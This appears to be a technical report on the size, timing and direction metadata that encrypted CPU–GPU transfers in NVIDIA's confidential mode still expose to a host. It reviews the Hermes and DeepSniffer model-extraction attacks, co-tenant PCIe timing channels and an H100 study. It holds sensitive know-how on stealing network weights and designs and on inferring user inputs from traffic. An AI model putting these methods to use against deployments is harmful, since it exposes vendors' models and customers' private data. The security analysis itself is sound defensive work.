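# What encrypted PCIe transfers between a confidential virtual machine and a GPU still reveal to the host

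## How a confidential virtual machine and a GPU exchange encrypted data

Confidential computing uses hardware features that let a customer run software on a rented computer while keeping the computer's owner from reading the data. It started with central processors (CPUs), and since 2023 NVIDIA has also offered it on its graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in modern neural networks. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through memory and wiring that the owner controls. The owner cannot decrypt this data but can see when each transfer happens, in which direction and often how large it is.

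It is not known whether what the host can still observe is enough to expose a neural network's design or something about the text and images a customer feeds into it. Nobody appears to have published a complete attack of this kind on a production GPU with its protection on. The evidence comes from performance measurements with protection on, attacks on hardware without it, and calculation.

### The server, the virtual machine and the GPU

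A cloud provider usually divides a physical server into virtual machines (VMs) using a program called a hypervisor. Each VM behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the server's administrators can read the memory of every VM. Here, "the host" means the hypervisor and the server's own operating system, firmware and administrators.

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory and registers the processor protects from the host. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes how the memory is protected. Each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory chips and decrypts it as it is read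 back.

The GPU is separate from the processor that runs the confidential virtual machine (VM) and has its own memory. The two are connected by PCIe, the standard high-speed link for add-on hardware. A neural network runs on the GPU as a sequence of kernels, programs that each carry out one step, such as a matrix multiplication. The CPU starts a kernel with a command called a kernel launch. NVIDIA's driver, the software inside the VM that operates the GPU, writes such commands into blocks of memory called pushbuffers. The GPU signals completion by updating a value in memory called the completion semaphore. PCIe therefore carries commands and acknowledgements as well as data in both directions.

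NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode extends the confidential VM to the GPU. It arrived with the Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. NVIDIA opened it to early users in July 2023 and made it generally available with version 12.4 of CUDA, its GPU programming platform. In this mode, a firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory. Data in this protected GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls the Compute Protected Region, is plaintext, so kernels lose almost no speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed a large matrix multiplication on a B300, a GPU from the newer Blackwell generation, and got 0.998 times the normal speed with confidential mode on.

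Before any customer data moves, the VM's driver opens a session with the GSP, a processor inside the GPU that manages its resources, and both sides derive a set of keys from one shared secret. Many of these keys belong to the copy engines, the units that move data across PCIe and encrypt or decrypt it on the way. Gu and colleagues count eight logical copy engines on an H100. Each engine has one key per direction for ordinary programs and another per direction for the operating system's drivers, for a total of 32 keys. Another processor, SEC2, checks and decrypts protected commands. The VM can also request a signed report on the GPU's hardware and firmware, and by default CUDA programs start only after that report passes inspection.

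### Why the GPU cannot simply fetch the data

A GPU normally gets its input through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read main memory without involving the CPU. It cannot read a confidential VM's private memory this way. The processor treats devices as untrusted because the host chooses which devices to plug in and what to put between them and the CPU. The memory is also encrypted with a key that the GPU does not have.

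The VM can mark some of its pages as shared, which leaves them unprotected and lets both the GPU and the host access them. The driver uses these pages as a bounce buffer, which holds encrypted data until the receiving side reads it (Gu and colleagues call this a "staging buffer"). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from NVIDIA (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), acknowledges that anyone in the system can access these pages. Confidentiality therefore depends entirely on encrypting the data in them.

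In a newer design, the GPU reaches private memory directly over an encrypted link, but this requires support from the processor, the GPU and the software. Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, report that both Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that B200 GPUs also used them with driver version 595. They also found that the GPU driver manages its own buffers. In their tests, Linux's general bounce buffer for confidential VMs handled disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic. This presumably makes GPU traffic easier to observe, since it isn't mixed with the VM's other traffic.

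### One tensor, there and back

Suppose a clinic runs a classifier for skin photographs in a confidential VM. Each photograph enters the network as a tensor, an array of numbers. The photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and four bytes per value, so the tensor takes up 602,112 bytes. The network returns ten four-byte scores, one per possible diagnosis, which take up 40 bytes.

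The tensor begins in the VM's private memory. When the program asks CUDA to copy it to the GPU, the driver encrypts it on the CPU with the key for outgoing data and places the ciphertext in the bounce buffer, where the host can first see it. The driver then submits a command for a copy engine to fetch the ciphertext. The command has its own protection, although Gu and colleagues found some control fields in plaintext on the H100. The copy engine reads the ciphertext across PCIe, where someone with a bus analyser could also record it. Inside the GPU, the engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into protected GPU memory.

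The kernels then run, and the hardware stops them from accessing any memory outside the protected part. To send the 40 bytes back, a copy engine encrypts them with the key for GPU-to-VM transfers and writes them to a bounce buffer. An encrypted completion semaphore signals to the driver that they have arrived. The driver then verifies the bytes and decrypts them into the VM's private memory.

This account is partly inferred, because the part of CUDA that handles a program's own copies is closed source. Gu and colleagues replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy and saw which keys CUDA used, but they label their description of the path for user data as reasoned speculation. Two performance studies in confidential mode support it. Asad and Grunseid put a probe on OpenSSL's decryption function while copying 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the VM. They recorded 17,505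 calls averaging about 517 KB each, which they take to be the size of the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang disabled the CPU's special instructions for AES, the cipher in use, and the combined transfer rate in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second, which would be unlikely if the CPU were not doing the encryption.

A large copy crosses in pieces of about 517 KB. The clinic's tensor is slightly larger than one piece, so it would cross as two if the buffer is the same size in both directions, but Asad and Grunseid measured only the path out of the GPU. The host can still add up the pieces to find the total size, though it has to work out which pieces belong together.

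### What the encryption hides

The driver and the copy engines use AES-GCM, a widely used method of authenticated encryption, which keeps data secret and detects changes to it. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) defines the standard interface, in which encryption takes a secret key, a nonce (a number that must never be used twice with the same key), the plaintext and, optionally, associated data that the method authenticates but does not encrypt.

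Inside, AES turns the key and a running counter, which starts from the nonce, into a string of random-looking bits, the keystream *S*. The ciphertext *C* is the plaintext *P* combined with it bit by bit:

C = P ⊕ S

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, which yields 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The receiver generates the same keystream *S* and applies it again to recover *P*. The method uses only as much keystream as there is plaintext, so *C* is as long as *P*. The method then computes a 16-byte authentication tag over the ciphertext and the associated data, and appends it to the ciphertext. In McGrew's specification, the output is always exactly 16 bytes longer than the input. The clinic's 40 bytes of scores become 56, and subtracting 16 gives the original length.

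The nonce is 12 bytes long, and the sender need not transmit it if the receiver can work it out, as in NVIDIA's design. Nertney and Mandakolathur, who call the nonce an initialization vector, explain that both ends keep a counter and advance it after every message, and that the receiver uses its own count rather than a transmitted value. If the host records a message and sends it again, the receiver's counter has moved on, so the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The changing nonce also means that the same photograph sent twice produces two ciphertexts with no visible relation, so the host cannot spot repeats by comparing bytes. These protections depend on the nonce never repeating. If it did, an observer could combine the two ciphertexts to obtain P₁ ⊕ P₂, could often recover both messages from it, and could forge new ones.

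*Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* (Bozhko, 2025) defines confidentiality for AEAD algorithms as a guarantee that the plaintext is not available to an adversary, even one who interferes actively, as long as nonces do not repeat. In the usual formal version, the adversary picks two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them and has to identify which was encrypted. The lengths must match because the adversary could otherwise tell the messages apart by the length of the ciphertext. A proof that AES-GCM is secure therefore does not cover what an observer could learn by counting bytes.

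Cryptographers have long known that the length of a ciphertext can reveal what the message says. In 2015, participants on the mailing list for TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, discussed an attack that could tell whether an encrypted message read "YES" or "NO". The attack required some tampering and worked against an older mode of encryption that pads messages to a fixed block size. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson pointed out in *AAED ciphers* (2015) that with AES-GCM, an eavesdropper can tell the two messages apart from the length of the ciphertext alone, because "YES" is one byte longer than "NO".

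### Size and time as information

A transfer's metadata includes its size, time, direction and place in the queue, but not its content. A side channel is an observable effect of a computation that indirectly reveals something about its secrets. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey of attacks on such systems, separates side channels in a processor's internal components, such as its caches, from physical ones such as power draw, electromagnetic emission and timing. Watching a bounce buffer is simpler than most of the attacks in the survey because the host only has to observe memory it already owns, without an antenna or a program running next to the victim's.

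Suppose the clinic also handles X-rays of 1,048,576 bytes alongside its photographs, and its software runs a second, slower network only when the first one's result is suspicious. An observer on the host can tell from the input size which examination each patient had, and can see that most photographs produce a 40-byte answer after 6 milliseconds while a few take 50. If the observer knows how the software works, these timings allow a fair guess at which patients had a suspicious result, without decrypting anything. An observer who didn't know about the second network couldn't interpret the longer delay this way. The example is invented, and real traffic is much less tidy.

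Size and time are not independent, because larger transfers take longer. Asad and Grunseid measured throughput for six transfer sizes on one B200 in confidential mode. Dividing size by throughput gives a rough duration for each:

| Transfer size | Measured throughput | Duration, by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | about 31 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | about 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | about 53 µs |
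| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | about 145 µs |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | about 1.8 ms |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | about 7 ms |

The host can estimate the size of a large transfer well from timing alone, but this works poorly for small transfers. Going from 4 to 64 KB adds only about 4 microseconds, because most of the time goes to fixed setup. For small transfers, the host would have to read the length from the buffer or the PCIe traffic. It can do so because it has access to both, but none of these studies tested how precisely. For example, if the driver rounds lengths up before encrypting, the host sees the rounded length, and outsiders cannot look up whether the driver does this because CUDA's source is closed.

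Confidential mode also effectively makes copies run one after another if they belong to the same CUDA context, which is roughly one program's session on the GPU. Programs normally save time by running several copies at once. Yin and Wang issued 32-byte copies from the GPU, first through one queue and then through sixteen in parallel. The average time per copy fell from 17 to 13 microseconds without confidential mode, but only from 40 to 39 with it. This may help an observer, since sequential copies should be easier to tell apart than overlapping ones, but Yin and Wang were studying speed and did not test this.

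### What the threat model covers

A threat model states what an attacker may do and which attacks a system is meant to withstand. In Gu and colleagues' version of the threat model for GPU confidential mode, the attacker may control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, read the server's memory, and monitor and manipulate traffic between the CPU and GPU. The attacker may also move the GPU from one VM to another, install different firmware on it, or remove it from the machine. The model therefore includes an attacker who observes the bounce buffer.

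The threat model excludes denial of service, since encryption can't stop the host from cutting the power or refusing to run the VM. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring between the GPU and its memory. Simpler physical attacks are in scope, and one of the goals Nertney and Mandakolathur list is to prevent devices inserted into the PCIe or memory bus from leaking data or code.

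Version 1.3 of the white paper (August 2025) guarantees that the host cannot read the application's code and data, which are encrypted with 256-bit AES-GCM on every path into and out of the GPU. The sizes and times of transfers don't count as code or data here, so a host that logs them breaks none of the stated guarantees, even when it learns something the customer wanted to keep private.

The white paper's passage on side-channel attacks discusses the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets technicians log in remotely and inspect the hardware. In confidential mode, the GPU closes the paths from this controller to customer data and limits the controller's remaining access to anonymous information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a debugging port. The passage does not cover the size or timing of transfers.

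Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that performance counters, which developers use to see how their code runs on the GPU, could let someone infer what the device is doing. Full confidential mode turns them off for that reason. A separate developer mode turns them back on but keeps the encryption and the bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid ran into these restrictions when NVIDIA's profiling tool would not trace kernels. They also found that CUDA's function for timing events on the GPU could return negative numbers, which they attributed to a deliberate limit on fine-grained timers. NVIDIA evidently takes activity patterns seriously as a source of leaks, but these restrictions apply to measurements made on the GPU and don't stop a host from timing activity in a bounce buffer with its own clock.

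## Reconstructing neural networks from PCIe traffic before encryption

Between 2019 and 2021, before GPUs had a confidential mode, two groups of researchers published attacks on the connections around an ordinary GPU. One group copied whole neural networks by reading the PCIe traffic. The other worked out a network's design from when, where and how much the GPU read and wrote, without reading any of the data itself. Neither group's GPUs encrypted anything, but we can list the information each attack needed and check which parts encryption would hide.

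### Hermes: copying a network from plaintext traffic

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) considers a company that sells its neural network inside a machine, such as a surveillance system, kept on the customer's premises. The vendor encrypts the disk and protects the software on the CPU, and no other customer shares the GPU. The customer can still open the case, and has a reason to, since copying the network would save the yearly licence fee. Zhu and colleagues presented the attack at USENIX Security in August 2021.

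They used a PCIe protocol analyser, which sits between the motherboard and the GPU and records the packets passing in each direction. It could hold 8 GB, 4 GB for each direction. The host of a confidential VM is in a similar position to this customer.

Interpreting the packets was harder than recording them. NVIDIA does not publish the format of the GPU's commands. The packets also do not identify the layer (stage of the neural network) they belong to, because software on the CPU turns layers into kernels before the packets are sent. Most packets are irrelevant. The researchers captured 1,077,756 data packets while a small network for recognising handwritten digits processed one image, and about 20,000 of them were useful.

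The researchers started with networks they already knew, on the same models of GPU. To identify copy commands, they moved specially crafted data in both directions between main memory and the GPU, then searched the recorded traffic for it. To find the launch command, they repeatedly launched kernels with arguments they had chosen. A typical command begins with a header of nine four-byte words. The third word gives an address in GPU memory, the fifth gives the length of the data that follows, and the ninth gives the type of command.

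The researchers then built a dictionary of kernels. Most software uses NVIDIA's own library of optimised kernels, so the machine code for a given type of layer is fairly stable from one network to the next. They used NVIDIA's profiler to get the sequence of kernels in each known network and matched it with the code in the traffic. They also recorded where each kernel's settings sit in its launch command. For example, the number of filters in a convolution, a layer that slides small filters over an image, is 98 words into the command's data on a GTX 1080 Ti and 95 words in on an RTX 2080 Ti.

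With the dictionary ready, the attacker runs the unknown network on one image and records the traffic. The GPU fetches data by sending read requests, each with a tag, and the host replies with packets that carry the same tag. Replies to different requests can arrive out of order, but the GPU sends the requests in the right order, so the researchers first arranged the replies to match the order of the requests. They then kept only the copy and launch commands.

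The reconstruction works backwards from the launch commands, each of which contains the address of a kernel's code in GPU memory. An earlier copy command put the code there, and looking it up in the dictionary gives the layer's type. The launch command also lists the addresses where the kernel reads its input and writes its output. If a kernel reads from an address where an earlier one wrote, their layers are connected. Following these links shows how the whole network is connected, including any branches. Most of a layer's settings, which Zhu and colleagues call hyperparameters, can be read directly from known positions in the command.

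The weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, took more tracing. The launch command gives their address too, but the GPU had often copied them there from another part of its own memory. The researchers followed these internal copies back to the command that first brought the weights across PCIe, where they lay in the packets as ordinary numbers. Commands for very large blocks do not state the block's length, so for a convolution the researchers calculated it from the settings they had already recovered:

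number of weights = filter width × filter height × input channels × output channels

Channels are the parallel grids of numbers a layer reads and produces. A layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 73,728 weights.

Zhu and colleagues tried the attack on three image classifiers, each running on three GPUs: a GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti. The ranges below cover the results from all three GPUs.

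| Network | Layers | Weights and other learned values | Accuracy, original and copy | Launch commands | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit classifier | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 139–216 | 5–11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 628–903 | 11–17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 886–1,011 | 6–10 minutes |

Every copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original on 10,000 test images. Some copies lacked the original's dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training. These layers do nothing after training, so no trace of them crosses PCIe when the network is in use.

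These networks are small partly because the analyser's memory was limited. A version of VGG16 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, takes up about 500 MB, and its traffic slightly exceeded what the analyser could hold. Zhu and colleagues suggested using an analyser with a 64 GB buffer or making several partial recordings. The recording also has to include the transfer of the weights to the GPU. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that software that serves language models copies the weights to the GPU once, at startup, and leaves them there. An observer who starts recording later doesn't capture the weights, even if the traffic is in plaintext.

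Jain and colleagues also recreated the attack, though without an analyser. They logged the copies made by PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, and generated the corresponding PCIe packets. From this simulated, unencrypted traffic they recovered a small two-way classifier without loss. When they changed the software to place the layers in memory in a random order, the recovered classifier's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. I don't think this drop shows that shuffling would defeat the original attack. They describe Hermes as relying on layers arriving in the network's own order, but Zhu and colleagues followed the addresses in the launch commands, which would presumably still lead to the right weights after a shuffle.

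### DeepSniffer: working without the contents

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker with much less information. This attacker also has physical access to a device with a GPU, but cannot read any of the data on its connections and knows nothing about the network beforehand. The attacker sees only the timing and size of transfers and the memory addresses involved. Hu and colleagues state that the attack therefore works even when the data is encrypted, which makes it the closer precedent for a host attacking a GPU in confidential mode.

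The first version of the study, Hu, Liang and colleagues' *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), sorts these inputs by where the attacker gets them. PCIe reveals the size of each copy between CPU and GPU, and the events that mark the start and end of each kernel, which give its duration. The rest come from the memory bus between the GPU's processor and its own memory chips, where the attacker sees the time and address of every access and whether it is a read or a write.

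From these the researchers computed five features for each kernel:

- its duration
- the volume of data it reads
- the volume it writes
- the ratio of its input to its output
- how far back in the sequence it finds the earlier kernels whose results it uses

The features don't reliably identify individual kernels. NVIDIA's library has seven ways of computing a convolution and chooses among them at runtime, and one layer can produce more than ten kernels. A classifier applied to each kernel separately got about 30% of them wrong on average, and more than half in deeper networks.

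Hu and colleagues got around this by borrowing a method from speech recognition, where the rest of a sentence can often help identify an unclear word. Layers in a neural network also often appear in certain orders. For example, a convolution often comes before a normalisation step and then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, a type that processes sequences, to estimate how likely each kernel was to belong to each of seven layer types. A decoder then searched for the most probable overall sequence of layers. They used 8,500 randomly generated networks as training examples, so the method did not depend on having seen the victim's design.

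They measured errors as speech researchers do, by counting the fewest changes that turn the predicted sequence into the true one:

error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ number of layers in the true sequence

The error rates were 0.020 for AlexNet and 0.017 for VGG19, whose layers form a simple chain, and the attacker did not need memory addresses. With addresses, the error rate was 0.040 for ResNet34, which has shortcuts between layers, and 0.144 for NASNet, whose layer connections are much more complex. Adding 30% random noise to the features raised the average error rate from 0.08 to 0.16, so the method's accuracy falls fairly gradually with noise.

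The memory addresses also showed which layers were connected, because a connected layer reads from an address where an earlier layer wrote. Zhu and colleagues applied the same reasoning to addresses in launch commands. The sizes of the layers came mainly from the volume of data that ReLU kernels read, because these kernels fetch nearly all their input from memory rather than from the GPU's cache. Over PCIe, the copy into the GPU gives the size of the network's input, and the copy back gives the size of its output.

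DeepSniffer never recovers the weights, but an attacker can do something with the design alone. An adversarial example is an input with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker who cannot see inside the victim's network usually trains substitutes, builds adversarial examples against those and hopes that they also fool the victim. Hu and colleagues tested this on ResNet18 with 1,000 images, each time trying to force one particular wrong answer and using four substitutes together:

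| Design of the substitutes | Success against ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| A mixture of unrelated designs | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Designs recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

All four substitutes differed from the victim because the recovered layer sequence had small errors and the researchers picked the layer sizes at random from those that fitted the measurements. Evidently an approximate design is good enough for this purpose.

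The study's weak point is that Hu and colleagues took their inputs from the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40, an older data-centre GPU, and treated them as what a probe on the two connections would have captured. The noise test partly addresses this, but a real probe might miss events altogether, which is a different problem from recording them with a 30% error.

### Which inputs survive encryption

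The right-hand column below is derived from how the system works, not measured in confidential mode.

| Input | Attack | In GPU confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hermes | Unreadable, but their volume probably shows |
| Kernel code | Hermes | Unreadable, but its length may show |
| Settings and addresses in launch commands | Hermes | Probably unreadable |
| Number and order of commands | Hermes | May survive |
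| Sizes of copies | DeepSniffer | Survive, perhaps rounded |
| Duration of each kernel | DeepSniffer | May survive, less precisely |
| Volumes and addresses in GPU memory | DeepSniffer | Never cross PCIe, and out of easy reach on an H100 |

Encryption stops the Hermes attack as Zhu and colleagues carried it out. They listed encryption as the first possible defence, but added that the GPUs then on sale could not do it. Hermes was hardly a side channel, since it read the secrets directly from the traffic. Once the traffic is encrypted, an attacker can no longer copy the weights or look up the code. Because the nonce changes, an attacker could not even tell by comparing bytes whether a customer has loaded a well-known public network.

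The launch commands matter as much as the weights, because without the addresses in them, an attacker cannot tell which weights belong to which layer or how the layers connect. The evidence that confidential mode hides the launch commands is less direct. Gu and colleagues list kernel arguments and launch settings among the data that the system must protect, and they infer that the driver encrypts them and a processor inside the GPU decrypts them. The PCIe packets still carry main-memory addresses, which Zhu and colleagues used to piece long commands together. In confidential mode, those addresses lead to the bounce buffer and do not reveal where the data ends up in GPU memory.

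The visible length of each message could matter for kernel code as well as for weights. In the Hermes recordings, each kernel's code crossed in its own copy command. If that is still the case, the host might be able to recognise some standard kernels from ciphertext length alone. This is a guess, and it would fail if CUDA now loads many kernels in one block.

The number of commands is another possible clue. In the Hermes measurements, launch commands rose with the number of layers, from at most 216 for an 8-layer digit classifier to at least 886 for the 72-layer ResNet-20. They did not rise with the number of weights, since VGG16 has about 55 times as many weights as ResNet-20 but needed fewer launches on every GPU. Copy commands numbered between 24,000 and 29,000 for all three networks, so counting them would have done little to tell the networks apart. The digit classifier needed 139 launches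 on one GPU and 216 on another, so an observer would have to know the GPU model to interpret the launch count, but a host knows which GPUs it owns.

Newer software may remove even this clue. Jain and colleagues argue that serving systems for language models now rely on CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of kernels once and then replay it, so the layer-by-layer order leaves no trace during normal use. They did not test this by observing PCIe traffic. If they are right, a host watching such a system would see one launch instead of the hundreds that Zhu and colleagues saw.

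Four of DeepSniffer's five features come from the GPU's memory bus, and only the duration comes from PCIe. On the K40, the memory bus runs across the circuit board to separate memory chips, where an attacker could in principle attach a probe. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connection. That is outside the threat model and, according to Gu and colleagues, likely to damage the chip permanently. The packaging and the GPU's firewall, rather than encryption, therefore protect these four features. Hu and colleagues also suggested obtaining the read and write volumes from the GPU's electromagnetic emissions, but they relied on earlier studies and recorded no emissions themselves.

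Gu and colleagues write that encrypting the memory and PCIe buses makes both kinds of attack "more challenging". This understates the effect on Hermes, which cannot work without plaintext. The phrase is about right for DeepSniffer, because the host can still see the sizes of copies and perhaps the duration and order of kernels. Hu and colleagues did not report a test with durations alone, so their published error rates are of little use for judging how well an attacker with only this information would do. Using context from neighbouring layers cut their errors to about a third, but the guesses it corrected were based on all five features.

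However, such an attacker might not need to recover the whole design, since knowing only the model's family would be of some use. In the adversarial tests, substitute models from the victim's family succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the best unrelated substitute. Telling a ResNet from a VGG by transfer sizes and timing should be much easier than rebuilding either one layer by layer.

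## What the host can observe on a Hopper GPU in confidential mode

The host can collect the sizes and timing of transfers by reading the shared memory, watching the GPU's registers and interrupts, using the processor's PCIe counters, or putting an analyser on the link. The main evidence from a GPU in confidential mode comes from Gu and colleagues, who examined the shared memory and the registers of an H100. What the host could learn by the other methods is inferred from how the machine works or from attacks on unprotected GPUs.

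### Where the host can watch

The hypervisor can read any page that the VM has marked as shared, and the VM cannot detect the read. On their H100 server, Gu and colleagues dumped some of the shared pages from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and found encrypted messages preceded by readable headers.

This view is exact to the byte, but the precision of its timing depends on how often the host checks memory, which the study did not measure. A processor core can check a memory location at least once per microsecond. The shortest copies in Asad and Grunseid's tests took about 31 microseconds, so a core that did nothing else should detect each one. Detection would be harder if the driver spread its copies over many pages, because the host would have to watch all of them and read each message before the next one overwrote it.

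The host can time the driver more directly through the GPU's control registers. These appear to the CPU as a range of addresses, and the driver writes to one of them, called a doorbell, to signal that new commands are waiting. The hypervisor normally lets the VM's writes go straight to the GPU, which is fastest, but it could remove that access so that each write pauses the VM and transfers control to the hypervisor.

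If the host trapped doorbell writes, it would know when the driver submitted each batch of work. A batch can contain many commands, so the number of doorbell writes need not match the number of kernels. The pauses caused by trapping would slow the VM, which an attentive customer might notice. Trapping also works on shared pages, where the host could learn when an access happened without constant polling. All of this follows from how virtualisation works. Gu and colleagues describe the doorbell but did not test whether a host could trap it.

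The host can also count and time interrupts, the signals a device sends to get the processor's attention, if the host handles their delivery to the VM. Interrupts probably reveal less than the doorbell. In the driver code that Gu and colleagues could read, the driver usually detects finished work by repeatedly checking a completion semaphore in memory, which needs no interrupt. Memory faults, however, do cause the driver to run an interrupt routine. Counting and timing interrupts is also untested in confidential mode.

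Server processors count the bytes that cross their PCIe ports, and Intel offers a tool, PCM, for reading the counts. Tan, Wan and colleagues note in *Invisible Probe* that these counters cover only traffic that reaches the processor chip and miss activity at a separate PCIe switch. This matters little here because all traffic between the VM's memory and the GPU passes through the processor. The counters report only a total for each interval, so the host cannot use them to distinguish individual transfers.

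A total can still be informative. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) used a similar counter on the GPU, which covers 20 milliseconds at a time, to tell language models apart on a GPU without confidential mode. The clinic's photographs take 6 milliseconds each, so a counter this coarse would merge about three patients into one reading. Nobody appears to have published a test of processor-side counters against a GPU in confidential mode.

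An analyser on the PCIe link gives the most complete record. Zhu and colleagues used one to copy neural networks from unencrypted traffic, and on a confidential GPU it would record the same kinds of packet with encrypted contents. A PCIe packet carries at most 4,096 bytes of data, according to Side, Yao and Zhang in *LockedDown*, and many systems set a lower limit. The clinic's tensor of 602,112 bytes would therefore need at least 147 packets, and the analyser would record the time of each. It would also capture messages that a core polling memory could miss while reading another page. Using an analyser requires physical access to the server, which a cloud provider has. The evidence for this method in confidential mode is again only architectural.

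### What other customers can sense

A co-tenant, another customer's program on the same hardware, has none of the host's privileges. Four groups have still found ways for a co-tenant to detect a GPU's traffic, mostly by timing the co-tenant's own traffic. This works because PCIe links and memory controllers have limited capacity, so one device's transfers can delay another's. None of the four groups tested confidential mode, but their results give some idea of how much a crude measure of load can reveal, and the host can measure load more easily than any co-tenant.

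Tan and colleagues used a network card that shared a PCIe switch with the GPU and let a second machine read the server's memory without involving the server's CPU. From the second machine, they requested four bytes at a time and recorded how long each reply took. The interval between replies was about 1.3 microseconds when the link was free and rose to 9.6 microseconds when a large array was moving to the GPU and back.

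The researchers then recorded 1,000 training runs of ten known models and trained a classifier on 85% of the recordings. It identified the correct model in all the rest. They also tried to work out a model's layers from the recordings but could not tell where one layer ended and the next began. The attack can therefore identify a model it was trained to recognize, which is much easier than recovering an unfamiliar design.

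Side and colleagues doubted that many servers are wired this way, because a GPU usually has its own connection to the processor. Tan and colleagues had cited a deep-learning server with eight GPUs and a processor with only three full-width PCIe connections, so some of its devices have to share a connection. Both descriptions can be right for different machines.

Side and colleagues ran the attacker and the victim in separate VMs that shared one physical GPU through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. One VM could tell that another was copying data because its own 32 KB copies took longer. Two cooperating VMs used these delays to send messages at up to 90 kilobits per second. Browsers use the GPU to draw pages, so in a separate attack, the attacker could also use the delays to identify which web page a user had opened, with up to 95.2% accuracy.

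Miao and colleagues tested Multi-Instance GPU, a stricter form of sharing that divides the GPU's processors and memory between customers in hardware. They split an A100, the data-centre GPU before the H100, into seven instances and found that all seven still shared the PCIe link. When several instances copied data at the same time, each copy slowed down roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying.

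Miao and colleagues identified models by reading the 20-millisecond counter, which any program on the GPU could do without special privileges. The victim ran one of 12 language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and moved parts of the weights between main memory and the GPU during use. A classifier identified the model correctly 93.75% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. The constant movement of weights produced each model's pattern, so a model that fits in GPU memory would reveal much less to the attacker.

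The attacks by Side and Miao both require the attacker to share a GPU with the victim. In the H100 tests by Gu and colleagues, one VM had the whole GPU, which prevents this sharing but does not stop an attacker from using another device.

In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can use a second GPU to detect when the victim's GPU writes to main memory. The attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in main memory, and these reads slowed down when the victim's GPU was writing to memory attached to the same controller. If a language model kept some of its weights in main memory, the length of the slowdown rose with the length of the model's answer, with a rank correlation of 0.99. That figure covers only runs in which the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. With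 the three larger models tested for reliability, the attacker could do so in six runs out of nine.

The slowdown depended more on how many different memory pages the victim touched than on how much data it moved. At a steady 4 GB/s, the slowdown grew until the victim was using about 24 MiB of memory, then levelled off. Copies through an ordinary, unencrypted bounce buffer gave no usable signal. A confidential VM also copies through a bounce buffer, in pieces of about 517 KB in Asad and Grunseid's measurements. If the driver keeps reusing a small set of pages, Song and colleagues' attack would probably fail against a confidential VM too. This would protect the customer from a neighbour but not from the host, which can read the buffer directly.

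### How Gu and colleagues examined the H100

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with two AMD EPYC processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100s. They tested two confidential VMs, each with one of the GPUs assigned to it. One VM used version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and the other used version 570.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so the researchers could modify them to log each message as the driver prepared it. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents to work out what each processor inside the GPU does. CUDA's driver is closed source, so they could only observe its calls to software they could modify.

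The researchers made most of these observations from inside the VM, where the host could not make them. To work out what the host can see, they looked at where the driver puts each piece of data and whether it encrypts the data first. For the driver's calls to the GSP, they also confirmed the result from the host's side with the memory dump.

Researchers found 44 session keys. The copy engines have 32, and the GSP has six: two for remote calls, two for memory transfers and two for reports of memory faults. The last six protect messages from the CPU to SEC2. There are no keys for the other direction because SEC2 can decrypt and verify but cannot encrypt, so whatever it writes back to shared memory is in plaintext.

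The researchers also wrote a program that scanned the GPU's main register window, as a hostile administrator might. It read the 16 MB window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of reading a register field | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

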